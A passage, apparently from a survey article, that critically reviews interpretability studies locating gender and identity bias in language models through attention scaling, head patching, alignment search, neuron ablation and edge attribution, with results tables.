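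For each prompt, ATLAS averages the attention from the last position to the likelier candidate over all the heads in a layer, and selects the three layers with the highest average. These layers are typically about two thirds of the way through the network or later. ATLAS then multiplies the attention to that candidate in these layers by a factor between 1 and 0.01, trying smaller factors until b stops improving.

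The researchers score a set of prompts by averaging exp(1 − b) across them, so a score of 1 means no bias. On questions about gender identity, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.72 in GPT-J and from 0.50 to 0.67 in LLaMA 3. If every prompt had the same ratio b, it would have fallen from about 2.1 to 1.3 in GPT-J. The intervention raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.34% on average. In GPT-J, scaling attention in the selected layers worked better than scaling it in random layers or in those that attend least to the candidate.

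These results show where the model reads its answer, but they are weak evidence about where the stereotype arises. The answer is one of the two people named in the prompt, so reducing attention to "grandfather" should make "grandfather" less likely whatever the reason for the model's preference. ATLAS also chooses each prompt's scaling factor using the same ratio that the score is based on, which builds some improvement into the result. The effect could be compared with that of the same scaling on a question that the text does answer. If the scaling reduced the probability of the correct answer by as much, it would be acting on answers in general and not on stereotypes.

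Adiga and colleagues also tried selecting the layers with the largest difference in attention between the two candidates. This is the more obvious choice if unequal attention causes the bias, but it reduced the bias less. The layers that matter most may therefore be those that attend most strongly to the chosen person, even if they also attend to the other one. The representation of the chosen person could already include an association between grandfathers and discomfort with phones.

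### Heads that affect the pronoun

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, by Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), is the closest study of individual heads on prompts with a single occupation. They looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that bring gender bias to the last position. They combined 299 occupations with the 17 templates of Vig and colleagues to make 5,083 prompts, and paired each with a version in which "man" or "woman" replaces the occupation. Unlike Vig and colleagues, they swapped a head's whole output, which depends on both its attention weights and its values.

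They compared three ways of choosing heads:

- Causal mediation analysis measures the indirect effect of each head's output separately. The researchers kept the ten heads with the largest effects.
- Automated circuit discovery treats the network as a graph and tests the connections between components. It discards a connection if swapping what passes through it changes the difference between the pronouns' probabilities by less than 0.01. The heads that remain connected form part of the circuit.
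- Differential masking learns a number m between 0 and 1 for every head at once, and replaces the head's output h with (1 − m)h + m·h′, where h′ is the output from the counterpart sentence. Training rewards a large change in the pronoun, few heads with m above zero, and little change in the model's other predictions. The researchers again kept the top ten.

Five heads appeared in all three sets of ten. Three random sets of ten from 144 heads would have almost none in common, so the agreement isn't a coincidence. But the three methods used the same sentences and swaps, so any flaw in those would affect all three.

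Most of the selected heads are in the last four layers, not in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because identifying whom "she" refers to may need different heads from predicting "she". The type of swap may matter too, since changing only the attention weights would highlight heads that control which person gets attention, while changing the whole output would highlight heads that write the pronoun's gender.

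The concentration in a few heads may also be specific to small models. Prakash and Lee had to swap the attention output of whole layers to reverse the pronoun in LLaMA and Mistral models.

### From "this head matters" to "this head introduces bias"

Chintam and colleagues reason that the last word of the prompt usually carries no gender, so heads must introduce it from another position. Their argument holds for the last position, but it doesn't show that the heads introduce gender into the network. A head that copies a female component from "nurse" and a head that creates one would both pass all three tests.

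As in the earlier experiments on neurons, the counterpart sentences also introduce the definitional gender of "man" and "woman". A head could therefore rank among the top ten because it carries gender from "man", even if it carries none from "nurse".

There is some evidence that the selected heads carry definitional gender. A contest entry by cmathw, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, describes the rough structure of a circuit for predicting the correct pronoun from the subject of a sentence. Van der Wal's doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back* (2026), extends the work of Chintam and colleagues and compares this circuit with their results. The circuit contains six to nine of the ten heads that each method selected, so the heads that seem responsible for bias are largely ones that the model also uses to get pronouns right. Van der Wal thinks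 the bias is unlikely to originate in heads acting at the last position, and recommends examining the embeddings, earlier attention layers and lower MLP layers.

### Retraining the selected heads

If the ten heads were the source of the bias, retraining them should remove much more of it than retraining ten others. Chintam and colleagues tested this by retraining different parts of GPT-2 small on 25,844 natural sentences that contain equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They averaged the results over five runs. In the table, each of the three bias scores is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 0.50 is neutral. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which it prefers the grammatical sentence.

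| Part retrained | Perplexity | Grammar | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 27.6 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
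| Ten heads from masking | 27.8 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

(The paper gives the heads from circuit discovery exactly the same scores as those from mediation analysis, although the two sets of heads differ, so one set of figures may be a mistake.)

The best evidence for the selected heads comes from CrowS-Pairs, where retraining them lowered the score and retraining random heads did not. On the occupation prompts, which the researchers had used to find the heads, retraining the selected heads lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.81 or 0.82, while retraining random heads lowered it to 0.83. The model still preferred the stereotyped pronoun in more than four fifths of these prompts after retraining.

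The harm to general ability depended mainly on how much of the model was retrained. Perplexity rose by about 17% when either the selected heads or random heads were retrained, compared with 44% for the whole model. Retraining the selected heads left somewhat less bias than retraining random ones, for the same rise in perplexity.

Van der Wal repeated the experiment with translated prompts in two Dutch versions of GPT-2. In the small one, which reuses most of the English model's weights, mediation analysis selected almost the same heads as in English. Retraining them lowered the bias score on the occupation prompts from 0.80 to 0.60, but retraining random heads lowered it about as much, to 0.59. In the medium-sized model, which was trained from scratch on Dutch text, retraining the selected heads lowered the score to 0.68 or 0.69, depending on the method, while retraining random heads lowered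 it only to 0.77.

In the small Dutch model, randomly chosen heads learned the correction just as well as the selected ones. Even a clear advantage for the selected heads wouldn't show that they had created the association, since retrained heads may only offset a bias already present in their input.

### Shared routes for "sister" and "nurse"

Another way to distinguish copying from supplying is to compare stereotyped prompts with prompts where gender is part of the subject's meaning. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a test set for this comparison, with prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", which both call for a pronoun. For each type of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit of attention heads, MLP layers and connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

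In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for subjects like "sister" and for stereotyped subjects like "nurse" shared 66% of the components and 46% of the connections found in either circuit. The circuits for "sister" and "woman", which are both gendered by definition, shared 72% and 67%. The "nurse" circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour on "sister" prompts, compared with 88% for the "sister" circuit itself. The "sister" circuit recovered 75% of the behaviour on "nurse" prompts, compared with 89% for the "nurse" circuit.

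We would expect this pattern if the same heads copy a common gender component from "sister" and "nurse". The extra parts of the model needed for stereotyped subjects could be early MLP layers that add gender to "nurse", since "sister" may already have it from the embedding. They could also be later parts that look up the occupation. A single head could also store the links from both words to the pronoun in its weights, and Elhelo and Geva found heads whose weights map nouns to pronouns.

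Much of the overlap probably comes from the end of the process, where the model must choose between "he" and "she" for all of these prompts. When Veloso and Schütze asked for a stereotyped subject's gender in words such as "female", the circuit shared only 11% of its connections with the circuit that produced pronouns for such subjects. The circuits therefore depend more on the kind of word the model must produce than on whether the subject is stereotyped.

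### Changing only what a head reads

A better test would hold a head's attention weights fixed and change only the values. In the earlier example, the head contributed −1.2 to D for the nurse and +0.4 for the carpenter, a difference of 1.6. Swapping only the attention weight in the nurse sentence changes the contribution by +0.6, and swapping only the value changes it by +2.0. These changes add up to more than 1.6 because the value at "carpenter" normally gets less attention. Vig and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the attention weights in their two-person sentences, while Chintam and colleagues measured the combined effect of weights and values.

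Replacing the whole value would still change the nurse's identity along with any gender component. To separate copying from supplying, a researcher would have to change the vector at "nurse" more selectively, and only as an input to this head's values:

1. Estimate a gender direction from other words, leaving out the occupations to be tested.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and keep all the attention weights as they are.
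3. Set the gender coordinate of the vector at "nurse" to the average for occupations, leave the rest of the vector alone, and let the head compute its value from the result.
4. Measure the change in the head's contribution to D, and repeat with "carpenter" and other occupations.

If the head copies gender, its values at "nurse" and "carpenter" should both move to about −0.5, halfway between −3 and +2. With attention weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the contributions would be −0.2 and −0.1, so nearly all of the difference between the occupations would disappear. If the head's weights instead turn the identity of each occupation into a gender, the contributions should stay close to −1.2 and +0.4.

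Unlike an MLP layer, the head can't recover gender that a linear method misses, because its values are a linear function of the vector, apart from the rescaling before each layer. But if the estimated direction misses part of the gender component, a head that only copies that part would look like one that supplies gender itself.

If the head passes on only the information that the subject is a nurse, and a later MLP layer turns this into "she", the head's direct contribution to D would be near zero from the start, but swapping its output could still change the pronoun. The researcher would also have to trace the effect of the altered value through the later layers.

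Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used to study facts, is a narrower test. Blocking attention from "that" to "nurse" would show how much of the preference passes directly between the two words, and in which layers. ATLAS nearly does this when it reduces the attention to a candidate to 1%. But a block removes the nurse's identity as well as her gender, so the preference for "she" should weaken for both reasons.

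## Conflicting context: when the text states a pronoun that the stereotype contradicts

The prompts in the attention-head experiments mostly leave the subject's gender open. When the text has already referred to a technician as "they", a model should use "they" again, whatever it associates with technicians. If the enrichment account is right, the stated pronoun has to outweigh a gender component that is still in the vector at "technician".

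### The pronoun fidelity task

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, define pronoun fidelity as the ability to reuse the pronoun a text has given for a person. Each item in their test set, RUFF, begins with a sentence such as "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". Up to five sentences about someone with a different pronoun may follow. The item ends with a sentence about the original person that leaves the pronoun blank, as in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." Most of the models had to choose between forms of "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". Two people who each filled in 600 blanks got 99.8% right.

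When nothing came between the first and last sentences, the best model got 95% right. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The accuracy of decoder-only models fell further with each added sentence. With five added sentences, Llama 2 70B got 37% right, compared with 25% expected by chance.

A wrong answer can repeat the other person's pronoun, or it can be the pronoun the model would have chosen if given only the last sentence. Gautam and colleagues excluded items where both would be the same pronoun. In decoder-only models, the share of errors that repeat the other person's pronoun rose with the number of distracting sentences, to just under 85%. Errors that matched the model's own preference were less common, and they don't always reflect a stereotype, because without context every model favoured "he" overall.

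RUFF also allows a shortcut. The first pronoun in the text is always the right one, so a model could score 100% by copying it, without linking any pronoun to any person.

Training a model to reason step by step helps only a little. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms across six pronoun datasets, but on RUFF items with one distracting sentence it stayed close to what choosing randomly between the two pronouns in the text would give.

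### Three candidate mechanisms

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes of these errors inside ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used at most one distracting sentence, left out "xe", and presented each item as a multiple-choice question. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy from 83% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93% to 82% in Qwen2.5-72B.

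In their running example, "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day" comes first, then a sentence about a customer who is "she", and then "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". They tested three mechanisms, each of which predicts a different pronoun here:

- Group binding: the model has stored "technician" and "they" as a unit, and retrieves "they" when the technician comes up again.
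- Recency: the model repeats the last pronoun it read, "she".
- Stereotype: the model ignores the context and gives the pronoun it associates with technicians, "he".

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 items each. Every item pairs a base text, like the one above, with a source text. They transfer internal information from the model's run on the source text into its run on the base text. In each dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text and the third predicts a different one. In the dataset that isolates the stereotype, the source text calls the technician "she" and mentions nobody else, so binding and recency both predict "she". If the transfer makes the model answer "he", only the stereotype explains it. The other two datasets isolate recency and binding in the same way.

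The examples in the paper don't fully achieve this. The sources for the other two datasets also mention only the technician, so the last pronoun in them refers to the technician, and recency should agree with binding. The paper instead labels recency with the customer's pronoun from the base text. In the stereotype test, both texts are about a technician, so transferring the stereotype replaces "he" with "he". A transfer that merely damaged the information about "they" could produce the same answer.

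### Learning which part of a vector to swap

The researchers made the transfers with Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this method learns which part of a vector to replace:

1. Choose a mechanism and a layer, and work out which pronoun the model should give after the swap if the mechanism is right.
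2. Run the model on both texts and multiply the two vectors at that layer by the same rotation matrix R. A rotation loses no information, but it can gather something spread over many coordinates into a few.
3. Replace a block of the rotated base coordinates with the corresponding source coordinates, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the model's answer with the expected pronoun, adjust R and the edges of the block to bring them closer, and repeat over many pairs.
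5. Freeze both and test them on pairs that the training didn't use.

If M is a vector of ones inside the block and zeros outside it, the new vector is

x′ = R⁻¹ [ (1 − M) ∘ R x(base) + M ∘ R x(source) ]

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected pronoun, which Wu and colleagues call interchange intervention accuracy.

A moderately high score can come from a wrong hypothesis. Wu and colleagues tested four explanations of how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price lies between two limits. The two they accepted scored at or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85, but the two they rejected still peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. Trinley and colleagues report no random-rotation baseline, and many of their scores fall between 0.6 and 0.8.

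The method also requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they search the network for a match, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes as a "what-then-where" strategy. A match doesn't rule out other algorithms, and Trinley and colleagues accept that a single mechanism they didn't consider might explain the answers as well as their three do.

### Where the swaps worked best

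The researchers first searched for the layer at which each mechanism scored highest. The table gives that layer and the score.

| Model | Group binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 (0.78) | 8 (0.74) | 8 (0.78) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 12 (0.78) | 2 (0.60) | 6 (0.78) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14 (0.94) | 14 (0.67) | 16 (0.64) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 (0.62) | 10 (0.76) | 5 (0.72) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 (1.00) | 15 (0.90) | 10 (1.00) |
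| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 (0.74) | 7 (0.84) | 14 (0.76) |

These layer numbers come from the paper's table of search results and are inconsistent with other parts of the paper. For OLMo-2-7B, the text lists binding at layer 8, recency at layer 6 and the stereotype at layer 0. A later table also lists binding at layer 8 but swaps the other two. We therefore can't conclude from these numbers that the stereotype arises earlier or later than the other mechanisms.

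They wouldn't show that even if they were consistent, because they probably don't refer to the occupation. The paper measures every effect at the answer position and doesn't state where it makes the swaps. The base and source texts differ in length, so the last position is the natural place to make them. By then, attention may already have brought information about the technician there.

Trinley and colleagues next trained new rotations on each diagnostic dataset. On the dataset that isolates the stereotype, the stereotype's score ranged from 0.38 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B. Recency scored higher than the stereotype in three of the six models, including Gemma-2-9B, where recency scored 1.00 and both the stereotype and binding scored 0.60. The gap between binding and recency in Gemma is hard to explain, since both predict the same pronoun in that dataset and the search had placed both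 at layer 10.

To check whether the three subspaces are distinct, Trinley and colleagues applied each trained rotation to every dataset. In Gemma, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency dataset and 0.00 on the stereotype dataset. The binding rotation scored 0.44 on the stereotype dataset, and the stereotype rotation scored 0.70. In the other models too, the binding and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. They conclude that the binding and stereotype subspaces overlap and that the recency subspace is separate.

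Similar scores are indirect evidence of overlap, because two different subspaces can have the same effect on the answer. Size also matters, because two subspaces that each fill nearly half of a vector could easily share information about both the stated pronoun and the stereotype. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), the same method learned subspaces that took up 15% of the dimensions for one variable and 47% for another. Trinley and colleagues don't give the sizes of their subspaces or the angles between them.

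### Combining the mechanisms

No mechanism dominated in every model, so the researchers fitted a mixture. They took the idea partly from *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which describes three ways in which a model can retrieve one of several things that a text has linked: by its position, by the word it is linked to, or by a pointer to the thing itself. For pronouns, the score of each candidate a is

logit(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

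where g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Binding has one weight. Recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 2 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for the stereotype. If the technician is "they" and the customer is "she", the mixture gives "they" a probability of 0.51, "she" 0.31 and "he" 0.19. If the customer is "he" instead, recency and the stereotype both support "he". Their combined weight of 2.5 exceeds the 2 for binding, so "he" rises to 0.59 and "they" falls to 0.36.

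The researchers compared the mixture with the models' actual probabilities, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two distributions are identical. The score ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 across the ten models. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the mixture.

| Model | Full mixture | No binding | No recency | No stereotype | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
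| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 |

Removing recency and stereotype together hurt performance most in nearly all the models, while removing binding had little effect. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that binding can even add noise.

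The paper overstates these scores by describing them as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. A prediction of 50% "he" and 50% "she" has a similarity of about 0.97 even when the actual split is 70% and 30%. The fit also doesn't test the learned subspaces, because the researchers obtained the probabilities by swapping whole vectors. Dropping binding improved the fit for OLMo-2-13B, although the full mixture could have matched the smaller one by setting the weight for binding to zero. Differences of about 0.02 may therefore reflect imperfect fitting.

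A more serious problem is that the stereotype term for OLMo-2-1B reflects a general preference for "he". The paper defines each occupation's stereotype as the pronoun the model prefers without context, and OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse. The term therefore adds the same amount to "he" in every text. Qwen2.5-7B prefers "he" for nearly all the occupations. With the stereotype term alone, the mixture for OLMo-2-1B still scores 0.991, so a prediction that ignores the text does almost as well as all three mechanisms together.

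Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are better evidence, since they prefer "she" for nurses and "he" for mechanics. Removing the stereotype from their mixtures lowered the similarity by 0.003 for Llama and 0.023 for Gemma. Even Llama may not fall back on the pronoun it prefers without context. When the prompt included a distracting sentence, Llama was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", but only 33% of the time for "he" and 24% for "she". It seems to default to "they" in the multiple-choice prompt, although it preferred "they" for only a few occupations.

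### Heads that copy a unit and heads that copy a word

The last experiment builds on *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which found that some attention heads copy single tokens, while others copy whole words as concepts and are also used in translation. When the researchers switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Trinley and colleagues expected recency to use token-level heads, and binding and stereotype to use concept-level heads, because binding and stereotype both retrieve a pronoun tied to the occupation.

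They took each head's output at the last position from one text and inserted it into the model's run on a version with the technician's and customer's sentences in the opposite order. For concept-level copying, they ranked heads by how much this raised the probability of the technician's pronoun. They then set the top heads to zero, one after another, on 50 new examples.

| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy |
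|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 concept-level heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 0.07. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33, so after the removal something else in the text, or a default, was leading the model to choose a wrong pronoun. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

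Removing token-level heads, which repeat a recent pronoun, raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. (For Llama, the paper lists a gain of 0.40, but the two accuracies it gives differ by 0.28.) Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of copying compete, and that the model finds the right pronoun once these heads are removed. That interpretation holds only if accuracy means the share of answers with the technician's pronoun. The paper's example lists the customer's "she" as the target for token-level copying, and if accuracy counts "she" as correct, the gain would mean more wrong answers. The drop in OLMo-2-1B doesn't depend on which pronoun accuracy counts.

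### What the conflict shows about the two accounts

If the stereotype and the stated pronoun do share a route, that fits the enrichment account. The text links "they" to the technician only after the first "technician", so that link cannot be stored in fixed weights. A head that supplies "they" must read it from a vector that the model has updated, perhaps the one at the second "technician". If the same head also supplies the stereotyped "he", the simplest explanation is that the early layers had already put "he" in that vector and the head copies whatever pronoun information it contains. If the head's own weights linked "technician" to "he", there would be no particular reason to expect the head to carry "they" as well.

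However, the researchers selected the concept-level heads using stated pronouns and didn't test them on stereotypes. Their evidence that the stereotype uses the same heads is the overlap between the subspaces. To test this directly, they could remove the 11 heads on a prompt like "The nurse said that" and measure the change in the logit difference, preferably in a model whose preferred pronoun varies by occupation. Even a large change wouldn't show whether the heads copy a gender component or only the occupation's identity.

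The mixture and the head removals are consistent with the stated pronoun, the latest pronoun and the model's own preference competing at the answer position, each adding to the scores. In the earlier formula, D = b(c) + k(c) · g(s), the two pronouns contribute to b(c), which can outweigh the stereotype while leaving it unchanged in g(s). A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the occupation's representation is free of the stereotype. A decoder could test this at the second "technician", which comes after the stated pronoun. An and colleagues found that a name's gender coordinate shifts when the name is mentioned a second time, after an occupation, so a stated pronoun might also change g(s).

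German offers a harder test because nouns for occupations usually show gender, as in "Tierärztin" for a female vet. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on a German version of RUFF. Without any introduction, the models almost always matched "he" or "she" to the noun. Adding a sentence about someone else still lowered accuracy sharply, and most errors repeated that person's pronoun. So models can repeat a more recent pronoun even when it conflicts with the gender marked on the noun.

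Mewes and colleagues also ranked occupations by how often a model gave them a masculine or feminine pronoun against the grammar. Within a model, the rankings for different grammatical cases, such as "er" and "ihm" (he and him), did not correlate significantly. If each occupation had one gender coordinate that affected every pronoun form, the rankings should have been similar across cases. But the stereotypes were weak in German, probably because the noun already determines the gender, and rankings of weak effects are mostly noise.

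## Ablation: removing neurons, features and connections

Ablation switches off part of a network for a single run. Patching shows whether a state from another sentence is enough to change the pronoun, whereas ablation shows whether the stereotype depends on a particular part of the model. Running other tasks with the same part switched off shows what else depends on it.

A part can matter even if removing it alone has no effect. Suppose one attention head carries the gender of "nurse" to the last position and contributes −2 to the logit difference D, while another head makes the same contribution only when the first is missing. Removing either head alone leaves D at −2, and removing both brings it to 0. Trinley and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting copying heads to zero one after another and keeping the earlier ones at zero.

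The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Setting an output to zero can give later layers a value they never receive from ordinary text. Resampling inserts the output from another prompt, so it has the same limits as patching. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

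### Single neurons

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, Alex D'Souza searched GPT-2 small for neurons that respond more strongly to stereotypes. He used StereoSet items with three possible words, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish" in the sentence about girls. Each neuron's score is

½ · (a_s / a_a + a_s / a_u)

where a_s, a_a and a_u are its activations for the stereotyped, opposite and unrelated words. Among attention outputs, 30 of the 200 highest-scoring neurons were in layer 0, more than in any other layer. Among feed-forward outputs, the peak was 33, in layer 4. An even spread would put about 17 in each layer.

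These peaks are poor evidence of where the stereotype arises. The scores are ratios, which become enormous when the denominator is close to zero. The highest score was above 700,000, while the median for feed-forward outputs was about 2. D'Souza also measured activations at the word that fills the gap, not at "girls", so a neuron may score highly just because it responds to "soft".

He then set the 100 highest-scoring neurons of each kind to zero, one at a time. On average, this reduced the likelihood of the stereotyped word by 0.03% or less, and between 41% and 51% of the removals made it more likely. Removing neurons unrelated to the stereotype would give much the same result.

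Removing neurons as a group had little more effect. D'Souza trained a classifier on attention-head outputs to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. It reached 73% accuracy in GPT-2 small. He then ranked neurons by their Shapley values, which measure how much each one adds to the classifier's accuracy on average across many combinations of neurons. Removing about 5% of the neurons lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. But when he zeroed the top neurons in the model itself, the average StereoSet score, where 50 is neutral, moved only from 55.97 to 55.85. In Llama 3.2 1B, it moved from 58.22 to 57.68.

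D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons contribute to the same direction in the residual stream, so the rest still carry the signal when a few hundred are removed. A simpler possibility is that the classifier relied on information the model doesn't use to choose its words. A classifier trained only on the embeddings also reached 73%, so much of its success may come from learning which words tend to appear in stereotyped sentences.

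### Connections between components

A neuron or head may serve several purposes, so some researchers instead remove the connections between components, called edges. Because every component takes the sum of earlier outputs as its input, a researcher can change what an MLP layer contributes to one head without changing what it contributes to the others.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many to test conveniently one by one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which extends to edges the gradient-based shortcut that Prakash and Lee used for heads. The model processes a clean sentence and a corrupted one, and each edge from A to B receives the score

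| (gradient of L at B's input) · (A's clean output − A's corrupted output) |

where L is the behaviour of interest. The gradient measures how quickly L changes with B's input, so the product estimates the effect of swapping that edge alone. The researcher then sorts the edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, applied this method to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. They put 320 professions into gender prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", with "broadcaster" as the neutral replacement, and 224 nationalities into the prompt "Afghan people are so", with "Emirati" as the replacement. L was the total probability of male words, or of words that made the sentence positive, among the ten most likely next tokens. This measure doesn't compare male words with female ones, so an edge that makes pronouns in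 general more likely can also score highly.

The paper concludes that a few layers and edges hold the bias. The important edges were mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama-2, which are 14 of its 32 layers. Lowering L by 90% required removing about 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. If these percentages are shares of all edges, 40% in GPT-2 small is about 13,000 edges, which is too many to describe as a few.

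The individual edges are more informative. In GPT-2 small, the top edge for gender runs from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. The embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences differ only at the profession, so this edge must act at that word, as the enrichment account predicts. But replacing "doctor" with "broadcaster" also changes which profession is named, so the edge's effect may not be specific to gender. In Llama-2, the top edge runs from the last MLP layer to the output.

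The top gender edges overlapped substantially between "did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "did a miracle, and everyone praised", but the nationality edges hardly overlapped between "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". In the GPT-2 models, the nationality bias also changed with the wording. GPT-2 small, for example, favoured positive words for 92 nationalities with the shorter wording and 141 with the longer one. This can't fully explain the low overlap, because the number in Llama-2 was 216 with both wordings.

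Chandna and colleagues then replaced the values on the top edges with corrupted ones and tested the models on judging grammar and finding names in text. In GPT-2 small, replacing 400 edges for nationality reduced that bias by 36% but lowered the grammar score by 23% and the name-finding score by 20%. Replacing 400 for gender reduced the bias by 22% and lowered the other scores by less than 3%, so gender seems easier to separate from general ability in this model. In GPT-2 large, however, replacing the gender edges reduced bias by less than 3% and lowered the grammar score by 6% to 10%. Chandna and colleagues don't compare these losses with the effect of replacing random edges.

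### "We" and "they"

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B use more positive words after "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" than after the same prompt with "They". The prompts covered 165 identities. The most useful part of the paper is its use of random edges.

The paper's evidence that bias is localised is mixed, because the attribution scores are concentrated in a few edges but the bias is not. The highest-scoring edges are in the middle and late layers, and in GPT-2 small and Llama-3, removing the top 5% lowers the total attribution score by at least 90%. But that score only estimates the edges' effects. When the researchers patched the top 5% in GPT-2 small, the measured bias fell by just 5.7%. When they kept only the top 30 edges, the bias differed from the full model's by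 61% to 86% of its original size, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

The claim of instability rests on the overlap between sets of the top 300 edges. After training on Shakespeare, Llama-2 kept only 2% of its top edges for "we" prompts. After training to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts, but 84% of those for "we" and "they" prompts combined. A real change in the network seems unlikely to replace every important edge for half of the prompts but keep most of the edges for all of them.

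The results for random edges lead to a different conclusion about entanglement from the one in the paper's title. The table shows the effect of patching 1% of the edges in each model. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations.

| Model | Edges | Bias | Grammar | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Top-scoring | −3% | −9% | −7% |
| GPT-2 small | Random | −2% | −13% | −5% |
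| GPT-2 large | Top-scoring | −15% | −12% | −24% |
| GPT-2 large | Random | −6% | −16% | −29% |
| Llama-2 7B | Top-scoring | −26% | −18% | −64% |
| Llama-2 7B | Random | −6% | −16% | −66% |
| Llama-3 8B | Top-scoring | −36% | −21% | −54% |
| Llama-3 8B | Random | −10% | −19% | −50% |

Patching the top-scoring edges affects the bias more than patching random ones, so the method finds something relevant. But both sets damage general ability about equally, so the damage may come simply from patching thousands of edges and isn't evidence that the bias shares its edges with other tasks. In Llama-3, patching the top-scoring edges raised perplexity by about 101,000, and patching random ones by about 303,000. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. Prama and colleagues warn that this general disruption may explain part of the fall in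 bias.

### What unstable edges imply

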